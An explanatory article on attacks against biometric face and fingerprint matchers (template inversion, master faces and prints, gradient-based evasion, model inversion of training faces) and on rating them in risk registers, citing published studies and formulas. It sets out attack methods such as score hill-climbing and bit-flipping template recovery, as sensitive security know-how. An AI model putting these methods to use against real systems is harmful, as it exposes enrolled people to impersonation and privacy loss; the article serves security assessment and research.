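# Model Inversion and Evasion Attacks on Biometric Matching Systems, and How Risk Registers Assess Them

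## How a biometric matcher decides, and where it can be attacked

Biometric recognition is the automated recognition of people by their bodies or behaviour, for instance by face, fingerprint, iris or voice. Phones use it to unlock, border gates to check travellers against their passports, and police forces to search crowds for wanted people. It relies on a biometric matcher, software that compares two samples and returns a score for how alike they are. Impostors have long tried to cheat such systems with masks, photographs and moulded fingers. Two families of attack target the matcher itself. Inversion attacks reconstruct a picture of a person from the numbers the matcher has stored or learned. Evasion attacks feed the matcher an input designed to make it decide wrongly. Organisations can weigh these threats before installing a matcher. A common tool for this is a risk register, a table of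 what could go wrong with a rating and an owner for each entry. Whoever fills in the ratings needs to know how the system processes a face.

### From camera to decision

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), a paper from a UK government advisory body, describes how an automated passport gate checks a traveller's face. A camera takes a picture, and software detects the face and crops away the background. A trained model, the feature extractor, then turns the crop into a template, or embedding, which is a list of usually several hundred numbers that represents the features of the face and their relative positions. The gate obtains a second template from the passport photograph and compares the two. In other systems, the second template was stored in a database at enrolment, when the system first recorded the face.

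Few organisations train their own extractor, because training can take millions of labelled photographs. Google trained one model on 200 million over four weeks in 2016. Most users buy a finished product, such as Amazon's Rekognition or NEC's NeoFace, and may learn little about the faces it was trained on. A system can therefore hold traces of both the people enrolled in it and strangers whose photographs were used to train it.

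Many of the best current face matchers compare templates by cosine similarity:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the two templates, $x\cdot y$ is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and $\|x\|$ is the length of $x$ drawn as an arrow. The result depends only on the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, the two-number templates (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) score 0.

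In the last step, the system compares the score with a threshold $t$. If the score exceeds $t$, the system declares a match and the gate opens. Some researchers write the same rule with a distance in place of a similarity. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines the cosine distance as $1-s$ and counts a match when the distance falls below the threshold. The deploying organisation chooses the threshold, often with little information, because vendors keep their scoring formulas secret and offer preset thresholds for a "confidence" value that has no meaning outside their own product.

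### Two errors, and what a watchlist does to them

Two pictures of one person never give identical templates. Faces age, light changes, heads turn. Every threshold therefore produces errors in both directions. Let $D$ be a test set of pairs of pictures that show different people, $G$ a test set of pairs that show the same person, and $F$ the feature extractor. Then

$$\mathrm{FMR}(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(a,b)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[s(F(a),F(b))>t\big]\qquad \mathrm{FNMR}(t)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{(a,b)\in G}\mathbf{1}\big[s(F(a),F(b))\le t\big]$$

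where the bracketed term counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person comparisons that the system wrongly declares matches. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person comparisons that it wrongly declares non-matches. Raising $t$ lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. A bank will usually want a high threshold and put up with some locked-out customers, whereas a photo app that suggests tags can afford a low one.

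Older texts and many procurement documents use the terms false accept rate and false reject rate. The World Bank's *Primer on Biometrics for ID Systems*, for example, defines the false accept rate as the proportion of verifications with a wrongful claim of identity that the system confirms. These terms mean nearly the same as false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate, but they apply to whole transactions rather than single comparisons. If a user may try three times, the false accept rate is higher than the FMR of the same software.

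The passport gate performs verification, a one-to-one comparison with a claimed identity. A camera that looks for wanted people performs identification, a one-to-many search, and the errors add up very differently. Suppose the FMR is one in a million and the watchlist holds 10,000 people. The software compares each passer-by with all 10,000 templates, so the chance of at least one false alert is

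$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}\approx 0.00995,$$

or about 1%. If 10,000 people who are not on the list walk past in a morning, the operators can expect about 100 false alerts. Should ten listed people also pass, and the software catch every one, some ten alerts in eleven would still be wrong. The same software with a watchlist of a million would raise a false alert for about 63% of passers-by. And at an FMR of one in a thousand, the level at which Jain, Nandakumar and Nagar (2008), in *Biometric Template Security*, report the results of a large face-recognition test of 2006, practically every passer-by would set off a list of 10,000.

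These figures assume that comparisons are independent and that the FMR is the same for everyone, but it varies from person to person. Speaker-recognition researchers sorted people into types named after animals, and *Biometrics 101* (Bolle, Connell and colleagues, 2002), an IBM research report, applies these types to other biometrics. "Goats" are hard to recognise and cause most false rejections, "lambs" are easy to imitate, and "wolves" are good at passing for others. An impostor who can choose a lamb as victim is far more likely to succeed than the average FMR suggests.

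A more basic limit, and an important one for risk assessment, is that an FMR measures only how often a matcher accepts impostors who make no effort to imitate the person they claim to be. Paik and colleagues call someone who does this with their own face a zero-effort impostor, and treat them as the weakest adversary. A system with a vendor-reported FMR of one in a million could therefore still accept a more capable attacker every time.

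### Eight places to attack

Ratha, Connell and Bolle (2001), in *Enhancing security and privacy in biometrics-based authentication systems*, gave the field its usual account of where such an attacker can strike. Busch (2017), in lecture slides, traces the overview of attacks in ISO/IEC 30107-1, the international standard on fake biometrics, to that paper. Jain and colleagues list the eight points along the path from sensor to decision. Their names for the attacks are terse, so the table explains them.

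| Point | Place on the path | What the attacker does there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensor | Shows the sensor a fake or altered face, finger or iris |
| 2 | Channel from sensor to feature extractor | Replays an old recording or sends in other data |
| 3 | Feature extractor | Tampers with the program so that it puts out chosen features |
| 4 | Channel from extractor to comparison module | Sends in a synthetic template |
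| 5 | Comparison module | Tampers with the program so that it puts out a chosen score |
| 6 | Template database | Changes a stored template |
| 7 | Channel from database to comparison module | Intercepts or alters a template on its way |
| 8 | Decision | Overrides the yes or no |

In their 2002 report, Bolle and colleagues extended the scheme to eleven points, adding the enrolment process, the channel that serves it and the application behind the matcher. Enrolment belongs on the list because an attacker helped by a corrupt supervisor at the enrolment centre can register an invented identity without having to fool the matcher. Morphing, a later attack on enrolment, blends two faces into one reference picture so that both people match it.

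An attack at point 1 is a presentation attack. An attack at point 2, where false data bypass or replace the real sensor, is an injection attack. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) studies injection attacks in remote identity checks, where the customer's own device does the filming. It describes an attacker who installs software that mimics a physical camera and sends a synthetic face through it, or swaps the victim's face onto their own in real time. A check that looks for the rim of a mask or the glare of a screen may then find nothing, because no mask or screen was in front of a lens. Bolle and colleagues judged points 1 and 2 the greatest threat to biometric systems overall. That was an expert opinion from 2002, not based on a count of incidents, though it fits the fact that an outsider can reach these two points without first breaking into a server.

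Template theft belongs at points 6 and 7, and the thief only has to copy the template, not alter it. Jain and colleagues describe how a thief can send a stolen template to the comparison module as if it had just come from the extractor, or use it to build a physical fake that may also work on other systems using the same trait. They also describe how an organisation can use a template to search other databases, for example to link a bank customer's fingerprint to a criminal record. Because a face, unlike a leaked password, cannot be replaced, researchers have put a lot of work into protecting stored templates.

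### Inversion and evasion on the map

The 2001 scheme gives neither inversion nor evasion a number of its own. In template inversion, the attacker uses a stolen template to rebuild a face, fingerprint or iris that the matcher will accept. Gomez-Barrero (2025), in *Impersonation Attacks on Biometric Recognition Systems*, draws this as a loop in which the template leaves the database, a reconstruction process turns it into an image, and the attacker presents the image to the sensor as a fake or injects it behind the sensor. In *Biometric System Security*, Adler considers the simplest case, an extractor that works approximately as a linear transform, $y=Hx$, where $x$ is the picture and $y$ the template. An attacker who knows $H$ can estimate the picture as $\hat{x}=H^{\dagger}y$, where $H^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse, the closest equivalent of an inverse for a non-square matrix. Adler called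 the reconstruction trivial for most face and iris templates of his time, although vendors had long maintained that nobody could regenerate an image from a template. Modern extractors are not linear, so this method no longer applies to them directly.

Model inversion, in the sense of recovering training faces, needs no template. The attacker uses the trained model, or its answers to queries, to try to reconstruct the faces of people whose photographs were used in training. These people may never have stood in front of the system's camera. The eight points do not cover the training set, because the scheme follows one sample on its way to a decision and training took place long before. An organisation that checks only the eight points will therefore miss this threat. Some papers use "model inversion" for both attacks, so a register entry under that name can easily list the wrong group of people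 as victims.

An evasion attack enters at point 1 or point 2 and takes effect in the feature extractor, without changing its code. In 2008, Jain and colleagues described the underlying weakness in general terms, using a hypothetical input that a matcher mishandles and always accepts. Although they noted that the flaw would not show in normal use, because the chance of a real face or finger producing that input may be negligible, an adversary who finds the input can use it at will.

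Presentation and injection attacks are defined by where the input enters the system, while evasion attacks are defined by how they work, so the categories partly overlap. Wearing spectacles with a printed pattern that disrupts the extractor is both a presentation attack and an evasion attack. Using a good photograph of the victim is only a presentation attack, because the matcher correctly identifies the victim's face and the system fails to detect that it is a photograph. A more robust matcher would help against the spectacles but not the photograph.

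Attackers also differ in whether they want to match someone else (impersonation) or avoid matching their own record (dodging). Gomez-Barrero gives the ISO terms for these attackers as impostor and identity concealer, respectively. Adler argues that dodging is generally easier because the features only have to change enough to confuse the system, in any direction. When he wrote, changing make-up, glasses or facial hair was often enough, although he added that better algorithms had already made such tricks less effective. Dodging can also work before the matcher is involved. If the detection software expects two eyes, covering one may prevent the system from creating a template.

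Which of the attacker's aims matters depends on how the system is used. At a passport gate, the danger is impersonation, since a dodger only locks themselves out. Dodging is usually the bigger concern with a watchlist, and a successful dodger triggers no alert for anyone to investigate. Dodging also helps an attacker get past de-duplication, the search an ID authority runs to check whether an applicant has already enrolled under another name.

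### What the attacker knows or holds

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can calculate how each pixel affects the template. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction between evasion attacks in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and treats transfer as a separate topic. Transfer means that an attack built on one model also works on another, so an attacker without access to the target can develop the attack on a substitute.

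Black-box attacks are much easier when the system returns scores. The attacker can submit a face, change it slightly, keep the change if the score rises, and repeat until the score passes the threshold. Gomez-Barrero's slides show such a hill-climbing attack succeeding against a face matcher using only its scores. If the system returns only accept or reject, the attacker learns almost nothing from a failed attempt, and most services also cap the number of tries. At an FMR of one in 10,000, a zero-effort impostor who tries 30 different faces has about a 0.3% chance of being accepted.

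The attacker may instead hold a stolen template, or be an insider, such as a developer who can quietly query the extractor. Paik and colleagues note that the operational assumptions in NIST and ISO/IEC standards often treat insider access to scores and exposed templates as unrealistic, and their own adversary is an ordinary user with a few accept-or-reject attempts. Yet they also show that such a user may still be able to get scores. Many operators run on a commercial face-recognition service, and privacy notices or published customer stories often reveal which one. Anyone can buy access to the same service and collect scores on faces they choose, without interacting with the target system. An assessor who records "decisions only" for such a system therefore underrates the attacker, even though the description is correct for the login page.

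### The risk register

A risk register holds one row for each risk. A typical row describes what could happen and gives a likelihood, an impact (how bad it would be, and for whom), an owner who answers for the risk, a treatment and a residual score. The treatment may be to reduce the risk, avoid it by dropping the feature, shift it to an insurer or supplier, or accept it. Organisations usually combine likelihood and impact into a score, though their methods differ, and the residual score is the rating after treatment. Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a NIST report, recommend registers for setting out cybersecurity risk and explain the value of combining ratings from single systems across the whole enterprise. A row for template inversion might describe an intruder who copies the template database and rebuilds employees'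 faces. It might give a low likelihood because the server sits on a closed network, a high impact because employees cannot change their faces, the head of security as owner, and encryption as the treatment. The residual score should reflect that ordinary encryption leaves the templates readable during comparison.

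## Mathematical limits on secrecy and robustness

Part of what belongs in such a row follows from arithmetic, before anyone runs an experiment. Suppose a thief has copied a template and can run the matcher against it at home, where no lockout or guard interferes. The thief feeds in the faces of strangers, one after another, until the matcher accepts one. Each face succeeds with a probability equal to the FMR, so the chance of success within $k$ guesses follows the watchlist formula:

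$$P(k)=1-(1-\mathrm{FMR})^k.$$

On average, the thief must try 1/FMR faces to find a match, where FMR is the false match rate. The median is lower, about $\ln 2/\mathrm{FMR}$, because a few long searches raise the average. Cryptographers express such counts in bits, where $b$ bits means $2^b$ guesses.

| FMR | Average guesses | In bits | Guesses for an even chance | The same, if any of 10,000 templates will do |
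|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 13.3 | 6,931 | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 19.9 | 693,147 | about 69 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 29.9 | 693 million | about 69,000 |

At a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, a template withstands offline guessing about as well as a six-digit PIN. *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (Durbet and Lafourcade, 2024) puts the lowest known FMRs at around one in a billion and compares such rates with cryptographic practice, which requires at least 112 bits of security, and 128 from 2030. No test could demonstrate 128 bits, because comparing everyone alive with everyone else would yield only about $3.2\times10^{19}$ comparisons, and the smallest FMR measurable with that many corresponds to about 65 bits.

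The last column of the table describes a thief who does not care whom they impersonate. Against $N$ templates the even-chance count drops to about $\ln 2/(N\cdot\mathrm{FMR})$. Enrolled people can also match one another by accident. Among $N$ people there are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, and the chance of at least one false match somewhere is

$$1-(1-\mathrm{FMR})^{N(N-1)/2}.$$

At a false match rate of one in a million, the probability that at least two people in a database match each other passes 50% at roughly 1,200 people. Durbet and Lafourcade write that it takes about a hundred people, but their formula gives the higher number. Both formulas treat comparisons as independent.

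The 1/FMR count also depends on the assumptions that the thief's faces resemble those in the test that produced the FMR, that the victim is a typical user, and that the thief learns nothing from failed attempts. A thief may do better because some victims are lambs (users who are easy to impersonate), a thief who knows the victim's age and sex can leave out unlikely faces, and one who sees scores can use them to get closer to a match. The count is therefore best read as an upper bound on the template's secrecy. *Attacks and Countermeasures in Fingerprint Based Biometric Cryptosystems* (2013) treats it as an upper bound on overall security and as a hint that a similarly efficient statistical attack exists.

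### Why protecting the template does not raise the count

Websites store passwords as hashes, scrambled strings that nobody can practically unscramble. This works because users type the same password every time. Templates of one face vary, so hashing them directly would lock everyone out. Designers have therefore built schemes that tolerate small differences, among them the fuzzy extractor, which has a precise definition. In the version given in *Efficient cross-domain multi-factor authentication* (2026), it consists of two procedures. At enrolment, $\mathrm{Gen}(w)=(K,h)$ turns a template $w$ into a secret string $K$ of $\ell$ bits and a public helper string $h$. At login, $\mathrm{Rep}(w',h)=K$ whenever the fresh template $w'$ lies within a set distance of $w$. The secrecy condition is

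$$\mathrm{SD}\big((K,h),(U_\ell,h)\big)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $U_\ell$ is a random string of $\ell$ bits and SD, the statistical distance, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In words, somebody who sees the helper string can hardly tell $K$ from random noise.

The definition seems to allow a 128-bit key drawn from a face, but the FMR rules that out. Take a thief who holds $h$ and wants to know whether some string is the real $K$. The thief picks a stranger's template, runs Rep on it and checks whether the output equals the string. If the string is the real $K$, the two agree whenever the stranger happens to be a false match, so with probability FMR. If the string is random, they agree with probability $2^{-\ell}$. The two cases differ by at least that much, so

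$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \mathrm{FMR}-2^{-\ell}.$$

With a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million and any key much longer than 20 bits, $\varepsilon$ cannot fall much below one in a million. Making the key longer does not lower this limit, because an attacker can guess a matching face and use the scheme to produce the key.

In practice the thief can often check each guess easily, since many schemes store a hash of the correct key next to the helper string. *Attacks and Countermeasures* works this out for a stolen fingerprint vault, a scheme that hides the real fingerprint points among decoys. An even chance of opening it costs $\log(0.5)/\log(1-\mathrm{FMR})$ decoding attempts with fingerprints from a database. That was less work than a brute-force search for the key, which itself took only about 49 minutes on the same computer. *Closing the Performance Gap in Biometric Cryptosystems* (2025)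 turns the cost into a security measure in bits,

$$\mathrm{FAS}=\log_2\!\left(c\cdot\frac{\log 0.5}{\log(1-\mathrm{FMR})}\right),$$

where $c$ is the cost of one attempt relative to a basic computing step. At an FMR of one in a million and $c=1$ this gives 19.4 bits. Making each attempt a thousand times slower adds ten.

Encrypting the comparison does not help if the thief still learns the outcome. Durbet, Grollemund and Thiry-Atighehchi (2023), in *Untargeted Near-collision Attacks on Biometrics*, point out that guessing needs only the accept-or-reject bit that every matcher must output. A secret kept elsewhere, such as a key in separate hardware or a password the user types, does help. A thief who has the protected template but not the secret cannot run comparisons on their own computer and has to use the live system, which limits attempts. Durbet and Lafourcade recommend applying such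 a secret on the user's own device, partly because changing it also lets the organisation replace a stolen template. Adler is more sceptical. He expects people to guard these secrets no better than they guard passwords, and once a thief has the secret, the original count applies again.

Slowing down each attempt delays an attacker. If one comparison takes a second, a million take about twelve days and 10,000 take under three hours.

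### An accepted face is somebody else's face

An attacker who finds a matching photograph by chance has a picture of a stranger, which may open the victim's account but does not show what the victim looks like. At an FMR of one in a million, about 8,000 of the eight billion people alive would on average match the stored template, and the attacker has found one of them. Durbet and colleagues call finding any input that the system accepts sample recovery, and finding the stored template itself reference recovery. Adler likewise separates finding an image that matches from estimating the original image, and notes that the second has a vastly larger search space. He estimated that the face features of his time contained between 37 and 45 bits of identifying information, by a measure on which the field had not agreed. A chance match at an FMR of one in a million provides only about 20 bits.

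For some systems, though, a thief who has found a match can recover the template with few further comparisons. One example is a matcher that stores strings of $n$ bits and accepts any string that differs from the stored one in at most $m$ places. The thief starts from an accepted string and flips bits one at a time until the matcher rejects it, at which point it differs in exactly $m+1$ places. The thief then flips each bit in turn, flipping it back before moving to the next. The matcher accepts the string exactly when the flipped bit was wrong. Durbet and colleagues put the total at no more than $n+2m$ comparisons, or 1,400 for a 1,000-bit string with a tolerance of 200, which is a tiny fraction of the guesses needed to find the first match.

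The method requires a way to submit templates directly, and it does not transfer unchanged to the lists of real numbers that most face matchers compare. A vault exposes even more, because a single false match reveals both the stored template and the key. A template is not a picture, but reconstruction networks can generate a face from one.

### What a security proof can cover

Cryptographers prefer to prove that a whole system is safe, and some have tried to do so for biometrics. *A Framework for the Security and Privacy of Biometric System Constructions* (Grierson, Buchanan and colleagues, 2024) builds on universal composability, in which the designer describes an ideal system that behaves perfectly by definition, then proves that no attacker can tell the real system from the ideal one. The proof still holds when the component runs inside a larger system. The paper distinguishes information-theoretic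 guarantees, which hold against unlimited computing power, from computational ones, which rest on the difficulty of a mathematical problem.

Neither kind can remove false matches. A biometric login has to accept samples that are merely close to the stored one, so even the ideal system admits an impostor whose face is close enough. *BioBind* (2026), a design that combines a check against double enrolment with privacy-preserving login, defines two events that concern people instead of data. Either a person obtains two credentials, or the system accepts a target's credential on a capture of somebody else. Cryptography alone cannot exclude either event, so the proof includes two bounds on the matcher's errors. One limits how often the matcher misses a person who has already enrolled, and the other, $f_{\max}$, limits the probability that a single capture from an attacker matches an honest user.

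The definition of $f_{\max}$ assumes an attacker who is trying to be accepted. *BioBind* therefore uses the false accept rate measured on a test set only as a reference value, not as a substitute for $f_{\max}$. The two numbers can differ greatly because of the matcher's geometry.

### How thousands of tiny changes add up

Let $x$ be the attacker's picture, written as a list of $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and let $S(x)$ be its score against the victim's template. Change each value by a small amount $\delta_i$. The new score is then approximately

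$$S(x+\delta)\approx S(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\delta_i,\qquad g_i=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}.$$

The number $g_i$ tells the attacker how fast the score rises as pixel value $i$ grows, and the full list of these numbers is the gradient. If the attacker wants to keep every change below some limit $q$, so that nobody notices, the best choice is to move every value by exactly $q$ in whichever direction raises the score. The gains then all have the same sign and their sum is

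$$q\sum_{i=1}^{n}|g_i|.$$

Some invented but plausible numbers show the effect. A face crop of 112 by 112 pixels in three colours contains 37,632 values. Suppose that each $g_i$ has a size of 0.001. Switching one value from 0 to 1 changes the score by only 0.001. Moving every value by two of the 255 brightness steps, each in the direction that raises the score, raises it by $37{,}632\times0.001\times 2/255\approx0.295$, though a person would hardly see the difference. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.0015. Ordinary camera noise will therefore practically never produce the attacker's change, so an FMR measured on ordinary photographs does not measure the risk of this attack.

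A stricter threshold helps little. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) gives decision thresholds for recent face models as distances $r$ between templates of length 1. Since $r^2=2-2s$ for such templates, these thresholds convert to cosine similarities of about 0.30 at an FMR of one in a thousand and 0.37 at one in ten thousand. An impostor who starts from a score of 0.05 and has the gradient above needs changes of about 1.7 brightness steps to pass the looser threshold and 2.2 to pass the stricter one. The stricter threshold therefore cuts false matches by a factor of ten but requires only about half a brightness step more from the attacker. The same calculation applies to dodging with the signs reversed, because the attacker must push a genuine score down past the threshold.

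This argument relies on an approximation that holds only for small changes, since a cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so attackers take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. They also need the gradient, which black-box attackers must estimate from scores or compute on a substitute model. Finally, the changes must reach the extractor intact, which is easy with an injected file but much harder with something a person wears in front of a camera.

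These arguments also don't prove that a particular matcher is weak, because the size of its gradient has to be measured. Photographs of two different people usually differ by far more than two brightness steps per pixel, so a matcher could in principle tell people apart and still respond only slightly to tiny changes. If a designer could prove that no change of up to $q$ per pixel value ever moves the score by more than $Lq$, for some constant $L$, then every impostor picture that scores below $t-Lq$ would still be rejected after any such change. It is hard to make $L$ small without ruining recognition.

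### One sample that matches many people

The gradient argument concerns one chosen victim. Other researchers have looked for a sample that matches a large share of the population, so that an attacker could try it on anybody. The FMR does not rule out such a sample, because it is only the average of $c(z)$ over natural samples, where $c(z)$ is the share of people whom sample $z$ matches. An FMR of 0.1% allows one face in every 400 to match a fifth of the population, provided that the other faces hardly ever match one another. Such faces would be extreme wolves in the animal typology. The FMR sets no limit on $c(z)$ for a synthetic sample, which appears in no test set.

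Phone sensors are small and capture only part of a finger, so phones store several partial impressions and accept a match with any one of them. Roy, Memon and Ross found that some partial prints, real or synthetic, match many people, and called them MasterPrints. Their synthetic prints were lists of ridge features, but Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) produced complete images in *DeepMasterPrints*. They trained a generator, a network that turns 100 input numbers into a realistic fingerprint. An evolutionary search then varied those numbers for three days, keeping the variants that matched the most people according to VeriFinger, a commercial matcher. The data covered 720 people with 12 partial prints each, split evenly between the search and the test.

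The table gives the share of test people matched by one such print, evolved from images taken with phone-type sensors. The last column is a rough yardstick, since even an ordinary stranger's print has a chance of up to 12 times the FMR of matching at least one of 12 stored impressions.

| FMR setting | VeriFinger (used in the search) | Bozorth3 (not used) | Innovatrics (not used) | Ordinary print, at most |
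|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.67% | 31.39% | 25.28% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 22.50% | 2.78% | 3.61% | 1.2% |
| 0.01% | 1.11% | 0.00% | 0.83% | 0.12% |

At 0.1%, the advantage on the matcher used in the search is nearly twentyfold, even against the yardstick. On the two other matchers it is between two and three times the yardstick. Bontrager and colleagues put the advantage on Bozorth3 at around 30 times because they compare with the bare FMR. They also considered 1% an unrealistically lax setting. At the strictest setting, the 1.11% amounts to four people out of 360. The experiment used only image files, and nobody cast the prints into a fake finger.

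Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, extended the idea to faces, where no partial impressions help the attacker. They searched a face generator's inputs for ones that produced faces matching as many as possible of the 5,749 people in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of photographs. At an FMR of about 0.1%, a single face matched more than 20% of them in some cases. To cover more people, they repeated the search, each time dropping those already matched. Nine faces, close to the number of tries some logins permit, together matched between 40% and 60%, depending on which of three face models they attacked.

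One side experiment suggests that the main limit on the attack is producing realistic pictures. Shmelkin and colleagues worked directly with templates from one model and found nine points within matching distance of over 90% of the collection. When they trained a network to turn those points into pictures, the best picture matched about 2%, and the face detector recognised only two of the nine as faces. An attacker who could insert templates after the extractor would not need pictures.

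In follow-up work, *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022) reports coverage of 40% to 50% on two systems that compare the 3D shape of faces. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) combines master faces with tiny pixel changes. Its attack starts from any face the attacker chooses and makes nine copies that look identical to human viewers but match different groups of people. Together, the copies have higher coverage than the 43.82% the paper cites for an earlier set of nine generated faces.

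### The reply from capacity

Terhörst and colleagues doubted that master faces would work on other face models. They tested the master faces published by two research groups on six newer models, using three photo collections that together covered more than 8,000 people. At an FMR of 0.1%, the loosest setting that the EU border agency Frontex recommends, a published face matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of the people, whereas Shmelkin's group had reported 17% to 22% for people left out of its search. The scores were similar to those of zero-effort impostors. The faces did no better on Labeled Faces in the Wild, which both groups had used to build them, than on the other collections. Terhörst and colleagues concluded that a master face exploits crowded regions in one model's template space, where that model separates people poorly. They note that the published faces are mostly very young or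 very old.

They added a theoretical argument. Think of templates as points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and suppose that a perfect matcher keeps all identities more than the threshold distance $r$ apart. The capacity $N(r,d)$ is the largest number of identities that fit. The coverage $\bar N(r,d)$ is the largest number that can sit within $r$ of a single master face and still stay more than $r$ from one another. The best possible master face then matches the fraction

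$$\eta(r,d)=\frac{\bar N(r,d)}{N(r,d)}.$$

For $r=0.4$, this fraction is 12.5% in two dimensions and 7.5% in three. With more dimensions, capacity grows exponentially but coverage grows only polynomially, so the fraction becomes negligible at the 128 or 512 dimensions of real templates.

The theory is weaker than the experiment. Terhörst and colleagues could solve the problem only for three to ten dimensions, extrapolated the rest, and advise using the curves only for orders of magnitude. More seriously, the theory assumes perfect separation between identities, which is the point in dispute. A matcher that kept all identities more than $r$ apart would have an FMR of zero, but the models they tested operated at an FMR of one in a thousand, so they do have crowded regions.

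The experiment shows that master faces built for one model are close to useless against another. It does not show how well a master face would work if it were optimised against one of the newer models, and Terhörst and colleagues concede that such a face might succeed. An attacker may need only paid access to the operator's commercial service to attempt this.

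## Laboratory studies: recovering training faces from a trained model

An attacker who uses model inversion wants the face of one specific person from the training set, whereas a master face may resemble nobody in particular. The attacker knows a label for the target, usually a name or a user number.

Almost all the experiments attack a classifier, a network with one output for each person in its training set. Given a picture $x$, a classifier $T$ returns a probability $P_T(y\mid x)$ for each person $y$. The attacker picks a person and varies the picture until that person's probability is as high as possible. Changing pixels freely seldom produces a face, because deep networks also give high probabilities to patterns in which people see nothing. Recent attacks therefore search only among pictures that a generator can draw. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*,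 give the general form:

$$w^*=\arg\min_w\big(-\log P_T(y\mid G(w))+\lambda\,L_{\text{prior}}(w)\big)$$

$G$ is a generator trained on public photographs of other people, and $w$ is the list of numbers that it turns into a picture. The first term, the identity loss, is 0 when the classifier gives a probability of 100% that the picture shows $y$, and about 4.6 when it gives 1%. The second term, the prior loss, penalises pictures that don't resemble public faces, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The attacker starts from some $w$ and adjusts it in small steps, using the gradient to reduce the total loss.

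### From 40 faces to generated portraits

*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes an early attack of this kind that used no generator. The researchers took ten greyscale pictures each of 40 people, using seven per person for training and three for testing. They trained three small networks: a softmax model with no hidden layers (7.5% test error), a network with one hidden layer (4.2%) and an autoencoder network with two (3.3%). For the first two, the attack started from a black picture and adjusted the pixels to minimise $1-P_T(y\mid x)$. For the autoencoder, it searched the network's internal code instead, and removed noise from the picture and sharpened it after each step, a crude forerunner of the later priors. Recovering a face took an average of 1.4 seconds for the softmax model, 21 minutes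 for the network with one hidden layer and 11 minutes for the autoencoder.

Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, then saw each reconstruction next to five photographs and had to pick the matching person or answer that nobody matched. For the softmax model, they answered correctly 75% of the time, and when the target was among the five, they identified them up to 87% of the time. Guessing would have been right under 20% of the time. The study's usually quoted figure, close to 95%, applies only to "skilled" workers judging the softmax model. Fredrikson and colleagues counted workers as skilled if they had done at least five tasks and got at least 75% of them right, and selecting workers by accuracy inflates the figure. Binns and Paterson (2019), in *Privacy attacks on AI models*, a post for the UK data protection regulator, cite the 95% without mentioning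 either condition.

The two networks with hidden layers were more accurate but gave blurrier faces, though workers still did at least twice as well as chance. This suggested that the attack might stop working as networks grew. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *The Secret Revealer*, wrote that attempts to invert even simple neural networks had produced nothing convincing. They added a generator that supplies what faces have in common, so the attacked model only has to supply what distinguishes one person. Later attacks mostly refine one part of this design. KEDMI trains the generator using the attacked classifier, PLGMI gives each target person a separate region to search, and the Plug and Play Attack (PPA) uses a ready-made generator of high-resolution portraits against many different models.

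### Deciding whether the face is right

Human judges are slow, so most later studies use a second network to score reconstructions. Researchers train this evaluation model on the same private photographs as the attacked model and count a reconstruction as a success if the evaluation model assigns it to the target person. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that succeed. Researchers use a second network because a search can produce a picture that only exploits a quirk of the attacked model. *DiffMI* (2025), a paper on template inversion, gives the same reason for scoring its pictures on models that were not used in the attack.

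Ho and colleagues found that this precaution often fails for classifiers. They collected reconstructions from 27 published attack set-ups, placed each next to four real photographs of the target and asked Gemini 2.0, Google's general-purpose model for text and images, whether the reconstruction showed the same person. The table gives some of the results. The attacked models learned to recognise 530 people from FaceScrub and 1,000 from CelebA, both collections of celebrity photographs. FFHQ contains 70,000 portraits from the photo site Flickr, and MetFaces contains faces from works of art.

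| Attack | Private training faces | Public faces for the generator | Attack accuracy | Same person according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.39% | 28.37% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.85% | 34.46% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.50% | 1.56% |
| PLGMI | CelebA | CelebA (other people) | 98.73% | 73.73% |
| PLGMI | CelebA | FFHQ | 88.67% | 48.47% |

Ho and colleagues took PPA reconstructions that did not show the target and ran them through the evaluation model, which still assigned 89.04% of them to the target. As a control, they gave it ordinary photographs of strangers, each paired with a randomly chosen FaceScrub name, and it assigned the photograph to that name in only 0.94% of cases. The failed reconstructions therefore contain a pattern that both the attacked model and the evaluation model classify as the target but that people do not see. Evasion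 attacks exploit the same weakness. It transfers easily between networks trained on the same faces for the same task, so the evaluation model is a poor check on the attacked one.

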